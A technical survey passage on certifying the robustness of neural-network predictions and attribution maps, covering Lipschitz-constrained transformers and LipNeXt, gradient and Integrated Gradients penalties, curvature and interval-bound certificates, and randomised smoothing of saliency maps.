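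The certified radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz bound, so a loose bound gives a tiny radius even if the network is robust. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, describe global bounds as typically too loose to be meaningful. The local Lipschitz constant around a single input is tighter, but computing it exactly is NP-complete, so exact computation is impractical for large networks.

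Limiting every layer's norm to one keeps the Lipschitz bound at 1, but the network's actual slope can vanish. If each of fifty layers passes on 90% of the gradient, the slope is about 0.005. In a binary classifier, an image at distance 1 from the decision boundary would then get a certified radius of only 0.005, and rescaling the output would not change that.

Orthogonal layers avoid both failures if the activation also preserves the gradient's length. The Lipschitz bound and the gradient's length then stay at one at any depth. With ReLU, if half of the gradient's squared length falls on inactive units at every layer, only 3% of its length is left after ten layers.

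### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers contain a layer for which this bookkeeping fails at the first step. An attention layer replaces each token (the vector for a word or an image patch) with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights themselves depend on the tokens. In the simplest case there are two tokens, each a single number, $a$ and $b$, and every weight matrix equals 1. The first token becomes

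$$(1-p)\,a+p\,b,\qquad p=\frac{e^{ab}}{e^{a^2}+e^{ab}}.$$

At $a=0$ both tokens get a weight of one half, and the slope of the output with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac12+b^2/4$. The slope is 25.5 for $b=10$ and about 2,500 for $b=100$, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every $b$. A large $b$ makes the weights more sensitive to $a$, and because the weights multiply $b$, it also makes any shift in them change the output more.

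The slope stays finite if something limits the size of the tokens. Transformers normally use layer normalisation for this, which rescales each token to a standard size. But Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalisation's own slope grows without limit as the spread of a token's entries approaches zero, because it divides by that spread. They also describe a version of attention that replaces the product $ab$ with a negative squared distance. This gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

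### Transformers with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept dot-product attention but limited the size of its inputs. They divided the dot products by $d$, the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. This makes attention 1-Lipschitz, provided that the root-mean-square size of its inputs is at most one. They also removed layer normalisation and, in a network with $N$ layers, replaced each residual sum with the weighted average $\frac{N-1}{N}x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$. After every training step, they capped the norm of each weight matrix at a chosen limit.

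The Muon optimiser makes this easier because its updates have a known maximum spectral norm. In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon reached both lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, a widely used optimiser.

The table shows results for transformers with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
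|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the constrained transformer's accuracy was little more than half of the ordinary transformer's. Matching the ordinary transformer required a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. Dividing any realistic margin by a bound that large gives a radius too small to be useful. The guarantee for SmoothGrad is proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so it becomes too loose to be useful as well.

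Most of that exponent probably comes from attention. With a limit of 16, each block without attention has a constant of at most about $16\times16/1.13\approx227$, where 1.13 comes from rescaling the activation. A transformer of this size usually has about twelve such blocks, which together contribute a factor of at most about $10^{28}$. Attention can contribute far more because its slope grows with the square of the token size, as in the two-token example, and the bound on that size grows with each layer. If the bound grows tenfold per layer, the attention layers contribute factors of $1$, $10^2$, $10^4$ and so on. Twelve such factors multiply to $10^{132}$, and the exponent grows with the square of the depth.

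The weight limits controlled the trained network in practice, although the bound they prove is too loose to be useful at this depth. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The limits also made it possible to train without layer normalisation. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the limits, the same architecture diverged.

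Small transformers did better. A three-layer model with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text and a lower loss than a larger baseline, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Modelling Shakespeare is also much easier than modelling internet text, so depth isn't the only difference between the experiments.

### LipNeXt leaves attention out

Hu and colleagues kept the Lipschitz bound at exactly one and gave up attention. Their network, LipNeXt, still has to move information between different parts of the image. They prove that if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution that acts on a single channel and preserves every length must have a kernel with exactly one nonzero entry, equal to $1$ or $-1$. Such a convolution shifts the image and may also flip the sign of its values.

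LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and leaves the rest in place. One block computes

$$Z=\sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

Here $S$ is the shift, $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, and $b$ is a bias. The learned term $p$ marks each position, because an image that wraps around has no edges to show where a pixel is. The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. Each of these operations preserves the length of the gradient.

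The optimiser keeps $R$ and $M$ orthogonal by multiplying them by a matrix exponential at each update, which normally takes a lot of computation. But large networks need small learning rates, so the update matrix $A$ is small and the first three terms of the exponential's series, $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$, are nearly exact. When $A$ is small enough for LipNeXt to use this approximation, it stretches vectors by less than one part in a million. These errors could accumulate over many updates, so the optimiser resets every singular value of $R$ and $M$ to one once per epoch.

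The table compares ImageNet results at a radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can have two billion parameters and still train well. But its size improves certified accuracy at this radius less than one might expect, since BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of it using about a twenty-third of the parameters. LipNeXt has a larger advantage in clean accuracy. LipNeXt might also improve with generated images, as it did on CIFAR-10.

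The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. An epoch takes 17.8 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, whose layers need Fourier transforms and complex numbers. LipNeXt also runs in 16-bit arithmetic, which occasionally caused overflow when training LiResNet. Brau and colleagues caution that at low precision, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. This matters more in deep networks because rounding errors can compound across layers. If rounding increased each layer's Lipschitz constant by 0.4%, roughly the precision of this number format, the bound for 128 layers would be about 1.7 instead of 1.

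### How much does depth help?

Hu and colleagues also varied LipNeXt's depth, using 400 ImageNet classes and a much larger radius of 1. In one set of runs they kept the width at 2,048 channels, so deeper networks had more parameters. In the other they kept the total at one billion parameters, so deeper networks were narrower.

| Layers | Clean, fixed width | Certified, fixed width | Clean, fixed size | Certified, fixed size |
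|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The network still trains without trouble at 128 layers, which would be very hard if its gradient shrank by even a few per cent per layer. But certified accuracy improves little beyond 32 layers. Quadrupling the parameters by going from 32 to 128 layers at fixed width adds 0.6 points, while quadrupling them by doubling the width of the 32-layer network adds 3.8 points.

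The exact best depth is uncertain. The two entries in the bottom row describe the same network, since 128 layers of width 2,048 have about one billion parameters, but they differ by 2.6 points in clean accuracy and 2.1 in certified accuracy. Both differences are larger than the gap between 32 and 128 layers in either set of runs.

These experiments measure only the network's predictions and don't test its explanations. Like GroupSort, each absolute value adds a corner where the gradient changes direction abruptly, in this case when the unit's input crosses zero. A deeper network has more of these corners. In a wide layer, each unit contributes only a small part of the gradient, so a single crossing may hardly change the attribution map, but limiting the Lipschitz constant does not prevent many units from crossing zero at once.

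### Differentiating through gradients

Penalties don't use a global bound, so a loose one doesn't affect them. Depth instead makes them harder to optimise. Drucker and LeCun called their input-gradient penalty double backpropagation, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a form of it that penalises the squared length of the gradient. A forward pass computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient with respect to the image. To find how each weight affects that gradient, the software then has to run backwards through both passes. This takes extra time, and also extra memory because the software must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass for the second.

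In a deep network, the penalty is also much more sensitive to the weights than the output is. Suppose each of fifty layers multiplies its input by $w$. The output's slope is then $w^{50}$, and the squared gradient is $w^{100}$. Raising $w$ from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the slope by about 23,000 and the squared gradient by about 500 million. A learning rate that is safe at $w=1.1$ would barely change the weights at $w=0.9$. The penalty therefore contains the square of the product that ruins the Lipschitz bound. Batch normalisation and residual connections reduce this effect in real networks.

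A cheaper method avoids the second derivative. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) first computes the direction $d$ of the input gradient, scaled to length one, and holds it fixed. It then takes a small step $h$ in that direction and uses

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|\;\approx\;\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}.$$

The right side contains only ordinary losses, so two ordinary backward passes are enough. The method was considerably more efficient than double backpropagation for large networks. The experiments included ImageNet.

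### Why IG penalties are harder still

Penalties on Integrated Gradients (IG) multiply this work, because IG is a sum of many gradients. With the MNIST settings for IG-NORM, each weight update requires differentiating 450 gradients per image: 10 in each of the 40 search steps and 50 in the update itself. Adversarial training with the same number of search steps needs 41 backward passes and no second derivatives. For traffic signs and flowers, Chen and colleagues cut the search to 7 steps with 5 gradients each.

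*Robust Attribution Regularization* reports that gradient descent became very unstable as networks grew deeper, and suggests that second derivatives may be the cause. The paper makes this claim in its discussion without a measured comparison of depths, but its experimental settings are consistent with it. The deepest network had only five residual units. On traffic signs, the learning rate for IG-NORM never exceeded a tenth of the rate for ordinary training, and training failed to converge when the penalty's weight was too high. The attribution term stayed large at the end of training even in the small MNIST network, so depth cannot be the only cause of the optimization difficulty.

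A side experiment on MNIST suggests how erratic this training is. It varied the number of gradients in the weight update from 10 to 100. Top-$k$ intersection rose from 67% with 10 gradients to 71% with 50, dropped to 64% with 60, recovered to 71% with 90 and fell to 60% with 100. It should have improved and then leveled off, because more gradients make the approximation of IG more accurate. The published result for IG-NORM on MNIST uses 50 gradients, the best of the ten settings, so it probably overstates what a typical run would achieve.

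### How far have penalties scaled?

The largest test of a gradient penalty appears to be in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on full ImageNet. The network kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks on predictions, which could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The best adversarially trained network kept 56.1%. This is a strong result for the penalty because it acted only on unperturbed images.

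It also shows an advantage of local penalties. A transformer with standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant to constrain, but a penalty can still reduce the size of its gradient at each training image. However, the comparison covers only predictions, not attributions.

Tests of attribution stability have been smaller or less favourable. Ivankay and colleagues trained AAT on the simplified Restricted ImageNet, and Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their vision transformer on ten ImageNet classes. On full ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training made a ResNet-50's gradient maps less stable under random noise. There is therefore good evidence that at ImageNet scale a gradient penalty still makes predictions robust, but not that it still stabilises explanations.

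### Steadier gradients, less steady attention maps

To explain a transformer's output, many users display its attention weights instead of computing gradients. These weights show how much each image patch contributed to a weighted average inside the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues find that training methods that stabilise gradient maps often fail to stabilise attention maps and can make them worse.

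Their explanation is based on entropy, $-\sum_j a_j\log a_j$, which is high when the weights $a_j$ are spread evenly and low when they concentrate on a few patches. Because softmax makes the weights sum to one, concentrated maps can change more. If one map spreads its weight evenly over $k$ patches and another over $k$ different ones, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 1.41 for a single patch but only 0.2 for fifty. In general, the higher a layer's minimum possible entropy, the less its map can change.

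A larger learning rate, which steadied the gradient maps, also lowers this entropy. It increases the weights used to compare tokens, which makes the softmax more selective. The vision transformer in these experiments has 197 tokens, so its maximum entropy is $\log197\approx5.3$. At a learning rate of 0.001, the average entropy was at that maximum in every layer, to the precision reported. At 0.45, it was between 4.0 and 4.9, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 55 to 134 tokens.

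The theorem gives only an upper bound on how far a small change in the image can move a map, so a concentrated map might still be stable. But the measurements support the concern, because in the first attention layer, maps that were further from uniform also moved further under attack.

High entropy is not a good remedy, because a uniform map carries no information. Raising the softmax temperature makes the maps more uniform, and a tight Lipschitz constraint has a similar effect. In the attention used by Newhouse and colleagues, inputs of size at most one and division by $d$ keep every score between $-1$ and $1$, unless a separate factor rescales them. With scores in that range, no token among 197 could receive more than 3.6% of the weight.

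Mehrpanah and colleagues instead removed the normalisation. Their kernelised attention applies an activation function to each of the two matrices that softmax attention compares, multiplies the results and uses the products directly as attention weights. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, a larger learning rate made the attention maps both more stable and more concentrated. Other activation functions worked less well, and on a small dataset the new layer generalised worse than softmax attention. Users also cannot reuse pretrained weights, because the attention mechanism has changed. The layer still lacks a Lipschitz constant because it multiplies functions of its input together.

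## Which approach can certify an explanation?

An attribution penalty certifies nothing by itself. A global Lipschitz constraint certifies the predicted class and a few kinds of explanation, but not a saliency map or an IG map. Certifying a saliency map requires proving a bound on how much the gradient can change around the input, and such proofs have given useful bounds only for small networks. For large networks, researchers certify a smoothed substitute for the map.

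### Three separate claims

For an input $x$ and a radius $r$, a certificate can establish any of these claims about every input within distance $r$ of $x$:

- the predicted class stays the same;
- the attribution moves by at most a stated amount;
- the $k$ highest-scoring features stay the same.

The attribution map can change even when the predicted class does not. If a classifier predicts the positive class when $\max(x_1,x_2)>0$, the class at $(1,\,0.99)$ is safe up to a distance of 1, but a step of just over 0.007 can change the top feature. Even a small change in the map can alter which features rank highest if they are nearly tied, as happened with the log-sum-exp. Conversely, $x_1$ remains the top feature of the function $x_1^2$ wherever $x_1$ is positive, although the gradient $(2x_1,0)$ grows without limit.

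By completeness, if the total absolute change in the IG map of the gap between two class scores is smaller than the gap itself, the gap cannot reach zero. A tight enough limit on changes in the IG map therefore also certifies the class.

### Why a trained penalty is not a certificate

IG-NORM, ART and AAT all search near each training image for an image with a very different explanation. A certificate needs an upper bound on how much the explanation can change, but a search gives only a lower bound, because a better search might find a larger change. Brau and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training, which can only approximate its inner maximum and so minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

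The two bounds can be far apart. For the maximum function, the derivative of the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient-based search from $(1,\,0.99)$ has no direction to follow. It finds a change of 0, although the true worst change within a distance of 0.008 is 1.41. The searches used in training avoid this failure by replacing ReLU with a smooth function, but their results still don't show whether they found the worst neighbour. They also cover only the areas around training images, and each search tests only the current weights, which later updates change.

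A network's explanations can resist attacks even when their robustness can't be certified. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo et al., 2022) tested an ordinary network trained on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. The network's explanations resisted attacks well, but the paper's certification method could prove almost nothing about their robustness.

The theorem behind ART gives an upper bound on how far the saliency map can move, but that bound depends on the greatest distance between the map and the image anywhere in the neighbourhood. Singh and colleagues only search for the worst neighbour, so they never compute that maximum. Suppose a search finds a distance of 0.4 and the neighbourhood has radius 0.1. The theorem then gives $2\times0.4+0.1=0.9$. If the true maximum is 0.8, the valid bound is 1.7, so 0.9 is not a guaranteed limit. Computing the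 true maximum would require a proven limit on how the gradient changes nearby, and that limit would be enough to certify the map directly, without the theorem.

### What a Lipschitz constant certifies

The margin and the Lipschitz constant certify the class in one forward pass. For explanations, the constant is most useful with occlusion, which scores feature $i$ as the fall in the output when feature $i$ is set to zero. In the difference between two occlusion scores, the original output cancels:

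$$s_i-s_j=F(x\text{ without }j)-F(x\text{ without }i).$$

Each term on the right changes by at most $Lr$ when the input moves by $r$, so the top $k$ features stay the same if the gap between the $k$th and the next-highest score exceeds $2Lr$. For the maximum function at $(1,\,0.99)$, the occlusion scores are 0.01 and 0. This gap certifies the top feature up to a distance of 0.005, though the feature actually stays on top up to 0.007.

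This derivation gives a 1-Lipschitz network a top-$k$ certificate, even if the network uses GroupSort and has a discontinuous gradient. The certificate takes one forward pass per occluded feature. Single pixels will rarely have large enough gaps, since blanking a pixel of value 0.5 changes the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by at most 0.5. Blanking a $20\times20$ patch of such pixels can change it by up to 10, so patches can have larger gaps, which makes a certificate more feasible.

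### A top-k certificate from a curvature bound

For the saliency map $g$, the relevant constant is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient itself, written $M$, so that $\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le M\|x'-x\|$. As with the gap between two class scores, the difference $g_i-g_j$ moves by at most $\sqrt2$ times as much as $g$ does, so by at most $\sqrt2\,Mr$. Write $g_{(k)}$ for the $k$th-highest score. The top $k$ features stay the same if

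$$g_{(k)}(x)-g_{(k+1)}(x)\;>\;\sqrt2\,M\,r.$$

Checking this one pair is enough, because the gap between any feature in the top $k$ and any feature outside the top $k$ is at least as large. The rule also holds if the software ranks features by absolute value.

For the log-sum-exp with $\beta=10$, the curvature is at most $M=5$. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the two scores are 0.525 and 0.475, so the certified radius is $0.05/(\sqrt2\times5)=0.0071$. This is almost exactly the distance at which the features swap rank. With $\beta=1000$ the gap between the scores grows to nearly 1, but $M$ grows to 500 and the certified radius falls to 0.0014, a fifth of the true distance.

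The same rule covers any map with a known Lipschitz constant. For SmoothGrad on a network with constant $L$, the earlier bound allows $M=0.80\,L/\sigma$.

### How large is M in trained networks?

The certificates of Singla and Feizi allow an estimate. To certify the class, their method looks for the point $x'$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2+\frac{f(x')}{M},$$

where $f$ is the margin between two class scores. At the minimum, the step from $x$ to $x'$ has length $\|\nabla f\|/M$. For nearly every image in an ordinary network, the certified radius is this length or somewhat more, so $M$ is at least the gradient's length divided by the radius. The table applies this to their MNIST networks, which had 1,024 sigmoid units per layer. The last column is a calculation made here from their average radii.

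| Layers | Average certified radius | $M$ as a multiple of the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | At least 2 |
| 3 | 0.069 | At least 15 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | At least 220 |

No two entries of a gradient can differ by more than $\sqrt2$ times the gradient's length. In the four-layer network, the top-$k$ rule therefore cannot certify any saliency map of the margin at a radius above 0.0045. By comparison, the attribution attacks on MNIST could move an image by up to 8.4.

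The bound is more responsible for this than the network. Singla and Feizi found that the gap between the bound and the largest curvature they measured on test images widened sharply with depth. Restricting the bound to the neighbourhood of one image raised the average radius of a two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58, but did not raise it significantly in deeper ones. Penalising the bound during training raised the four-layer network's average radius to 1.05, which suggests an $M$ of the same order as the gradient's length.

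Even then, images have so many features that the gaps between neighbouring scores are tiny. Take a gradient of length 1 with $M=1$, and suppose its 784 scores are evenly spaced from zero upwards. Neighbouring scores then differ by 0.00008, and the rule certifies an exact top 100 only up to a radius of 0.00006. A weaker claim, that at least 50 of the top 100 survive, holds as long as the 50th feature stays above the 150th, which is guaranteed up to a radius of about 0.006. But to break this claim, an attacker would have to bring 51 new features into the top 100, not just swap one pair. That requires changing the gradient by a length of at least 0.023, which raises the certified radius to the same value. Concentrated maps would have larger certified radii because the gaps near the top are larger.

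A curvature bound $M$ can also certify the class. Entesari and colleagues use the fact that, within a distance $r$, the margin falls by at most $\|\nabla f\|r+\tfrac12Mr^2$. Setting this equal to the current margin gives the certified radius. If the margin is 0.7, its gradient has length 0.6 and $M=2$, the radius is 0.59. A 1-Lipschitz network with the same margin gets a radius of only 0.49 from its Lipschitz constant, because that calculation uses the steepest permitted slope in every direction.

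They also tighten the constants by fixing one of the two inputs at the given image. The function $\tanh$ has Lipschitz constant 1, but no line from its value at 2 to any other point on the curve is steeper than 0.582. An attribution certificate compares one image's map with those of nearby images, so it can also use this smaller "anchored" constant in place of $M$. Penalising the curvature bound left the clean accuracy of a six-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network at about 62%, and raised the share of images with a certified class at radius 36/255 from zero to 52%. A similar top-$k$ test on saliency maps would need little extra work, because the network already has a proven $M$.

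### Interval bounds on the gradient

Wicker and colleagues certify the saliency map by letting every input feature vary within an interval and working out which values the gradient could take, instead of relying on a single constant $M$.

The maximum function is again a good example, written as a small ReLU network: $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. If each feature can move by up to 0.04 from the point $(1,\,0.9)$, the ReLU's input stays between 0.02 and 0.18. Because this range is positive, the ReLU has slope 1 and the gradient is $(1,0)$ throughout the box. If each feature can move by up to 0.06, the ReLU's input lies between $-0.02$ and 0.22, so its slope is only known to lie between 0 and 1. The backward pass then bounds both entries of the gradient between 0 and 1, which is true for every input, so the certificate gives no information about this one.

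So the method can certify ReLU networks, for which $M$ is infinite, as long as few units can switch on or off within the box. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attribute an earlier certificate to Lee and colleagues. That certificate gives the radius within which a ReLU network is linear and its saliency map does not change.

In a deeper network, the forward pass produces an interval for every unit and the backward pass multiplies intervals for slopes, weights and gradients. The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes. It produces an interval for each entry of the gradient that provably contains every value the entry can take. If the lower ends of the top $k$ intervals lie above the upper ends of all the others, the top $k$ features cannot change.

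The intervals are wider than necessary because they don't capture relations between entries. In the example, the two entries always sum to 1, but the box of intervals includes $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. This excess width builds up from layer to layer, so Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the intervals to the training loss. The penalty reaches zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the box. Unlike IG-NORM's search, this training step minimises an upper bound on the worst case, and the same calculation can certify new images afterwards.

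The experiments used fully connected networks with two hidden layers and small convolutional networks with over half a million parameters. The method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, and on networks as large as VGG16 the intervals become too wide to be useful.

Most of the certificates rule out particular false explanations. On two tabular datasets, one about income and one about credit, the attacker tried to push gender into the top five features. Only the networks trained with the interval penalty received meaningful certificates against this, and they lost no accuracy. On images, the attacker tried to make the saliency map resemble a bright square in a corner. For a fully connected MNIST network, the certificate covered the entire input space, so no image could produce such a map. Accuracy on MNIST fell by about two percentage points for each 0.01 added to the interval half-width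 used in training.

On medical images, accuracy fell by about 3 points for the chest X-rays and 5 for DermaMNIST, which contains skin images. On BloodMNIST, which contains images of stained blood cells, the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20 points. The chest and skin tests let every pixel value change by 0.025, or about 6 intensity levels, a far larger perturbation than the smoothing methods described below can certify on ImageNet.

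Guaranteeing that an attack cannot brighten a corner of the explanation map is much weaker than guaranteeing that the map is stable. Wicker and colleagues also bounded arbitrary changes, but they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the gradient by more than twice the gradient's original size. An attack that reversed the sign of every entry would change it by exactly twice its size, and so would count as unsuccessful.

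Interval bounds can also certify a network trained with a different penalty. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 128 units and a half-width of 0.0125, training with a penalty on gradient length allowed interval bounds to certify some explanations, though far fewer than training with the interval penalty did.

The same method covers changes to the weights, which matter if someone might edit a model to hide what it relies on. On the chest and skin images, it certified many explanations against changes of up to 2.5% in every weight.

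### Certifying a smoothed map

At ImageNet scale, the available certificates come from randomised smoothing, which averages a quantity over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose each noisy copy gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and $s_i$ is pixel $i$'s average. Levine and colleagues prove that if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s_i)-\frac{2r}{\sigma}\Big)\ge s_j,$$

then pixel $i$ stays at or above pixel $j$ for every input within distance $r$. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Moving the image by $r$ changes $\Phi^{-1}$ of any average by at most $r/\sigma$. The factor of 2 appears because one pixel may fall while the other rises. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $r=0.03$, a pixel that averages 0.60 is certain to stay above every pixel that averages less than 0.44.

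The comparison already applied to curvature can also certify the overlap between two top-$K$ sets. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels remain in the top $K$ if the $i$th-highest pixel is certain to stay above the pixel ranked $2K-i$.

A computer can average only a finite number of copies, so the certificate must allow for sampling error. For an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, with 50 noisy copies, a typical number for SmoothGrad, two averages must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the certificate applies at 95% confidence. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which reduces the allowance for error in each average from 0.395 to 0.031.

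Even that did not give useful certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad maps, scaled so that the largest entry is one. Sparsified SmoothGrad changes the map by setting the highest-scoring pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0, so each pixel's average is the share of copies in which it ranks near the top. This gave useful certificates at a radius of 0.03 for the top 20% of entries. A milder version that only clips the highest 1% of entries to 1 did nearly as well. A few extreme values had probably been pushing all the other scores towards zero, which left no gaps between scores to certify.

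*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) assesses each pixel separately instead of using the single overlap figure. The method adds noise with $\sigma=0.15$ to 100 copies of the image, computes an attribution map for each copy and marks the top $K$ per cent of pixels in each map. If the maps show with high confidence that a pixel's probability of being marked, or of being unmarked, is above 0.75, the method certifies that status up to a radius of $0.15\times\Phi^{-1}(0.75)=0.10$. Otherwise it leaves the pixel uncertified.

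Because the procedure uses only the finished maps, it works with any attribution method. Anani and colleagues tried 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer. At the input layer, they could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient or IG. The best results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. An uncertified pixel may still be robust, since the procedure may have failed to find a proof. The same procedure should certify more pixels for a network whose maps vary less under noise, and both attribution penalties and Lipschitz constraints might help to train such a network.

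A high certification rate can also come from an uninformative map. At the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the plain gradient formed almost the same grid pattern for every input. Most of its pixels were certified, but when Anani and colleagues combined four images into one, the certified pixels fell in the correct image no more often than chance.

The certified radii are small. Changing every value of an ImageNet image by one intensity level moves it a distance of 1.5, which is 15 times the radius of 0.10 and 50 times the radius of 0.03. The certificates apply to the map of votes, not to the saliency map or IG map of the network in use, and they do not cover the predicted class.

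The table compares the certificates by what they cover and what they require.

| Certificate | What it covers | Largest networks tested | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant and margin | Class | 2 billion parameters | One forward pass |
| Curvature bound | Class, saliency map and its top $k$ | 4 million parameters (class only) | One forward and one backward pass, once $M$ is known |
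| Interval bounds | Saliency map | Over half a million parameters | About four forward passes |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Overlap of top pixels in a map of votes | ImageNet classifiers | 8,192 gradients |
| Pixel-level smoothing | Status of each pixel in a map of votes | ImageNet classifiers | 100 attribution maps |

For IG, 100 maps with 50 points each take 5,000 gradients.

### When a certificate is wrong

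A certificate is sound if the property it certifies always holds, and mathematical errors can make it unsound. A certificate based on the faulty layerwise theorem of Srinivas and colleagues could be issued for an explanation that flips, and one based on the SmoothGrad constant that Agarwal and colleagues published would have twice the correct radius. Neither group used its result to certify individual explanations, but someone else might.

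Power iteration is another source of error because it can underestimate the spectral norms. The resulting error is larger in a curvature bound than in a Lipschitz bound, because the curvature bound includes the norms of early layers twice. If a network has fifty layers with equal curvature, and each layer's true norm is 1.3% above its estimate, the true curvature bound is about 2.7 times the calculated one, and the certified radius for the top features is too large by the same factor. Entesari and colleagues assume a single round of power iteration per norm when they estimate running time. That is reasonable during training, but a final certificate needs either enough rounds with a proven allowance for the remaining error, or a method that approaches the norm from above.

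Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in one published certifier for Lipschitz networks, the software that produced the mistaken MNIST certificates that Brau and colleagues describe. Those certificates were for the predicted class, the simplest of the three claims to check. Software for certifying explanations can fail in more ways, since it must also bound the backward pass. Running an attribution attack on certified images is an easy safeguard, because a single success within the certified radius exposes an error.

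Smoothing certificates have a known failure rate even when the code is correct. Levine and colleagues use 95% confidence, so up to one image in twenty may receive a false certificate. Anani and colleagues limit the failure rate to 0.1%.
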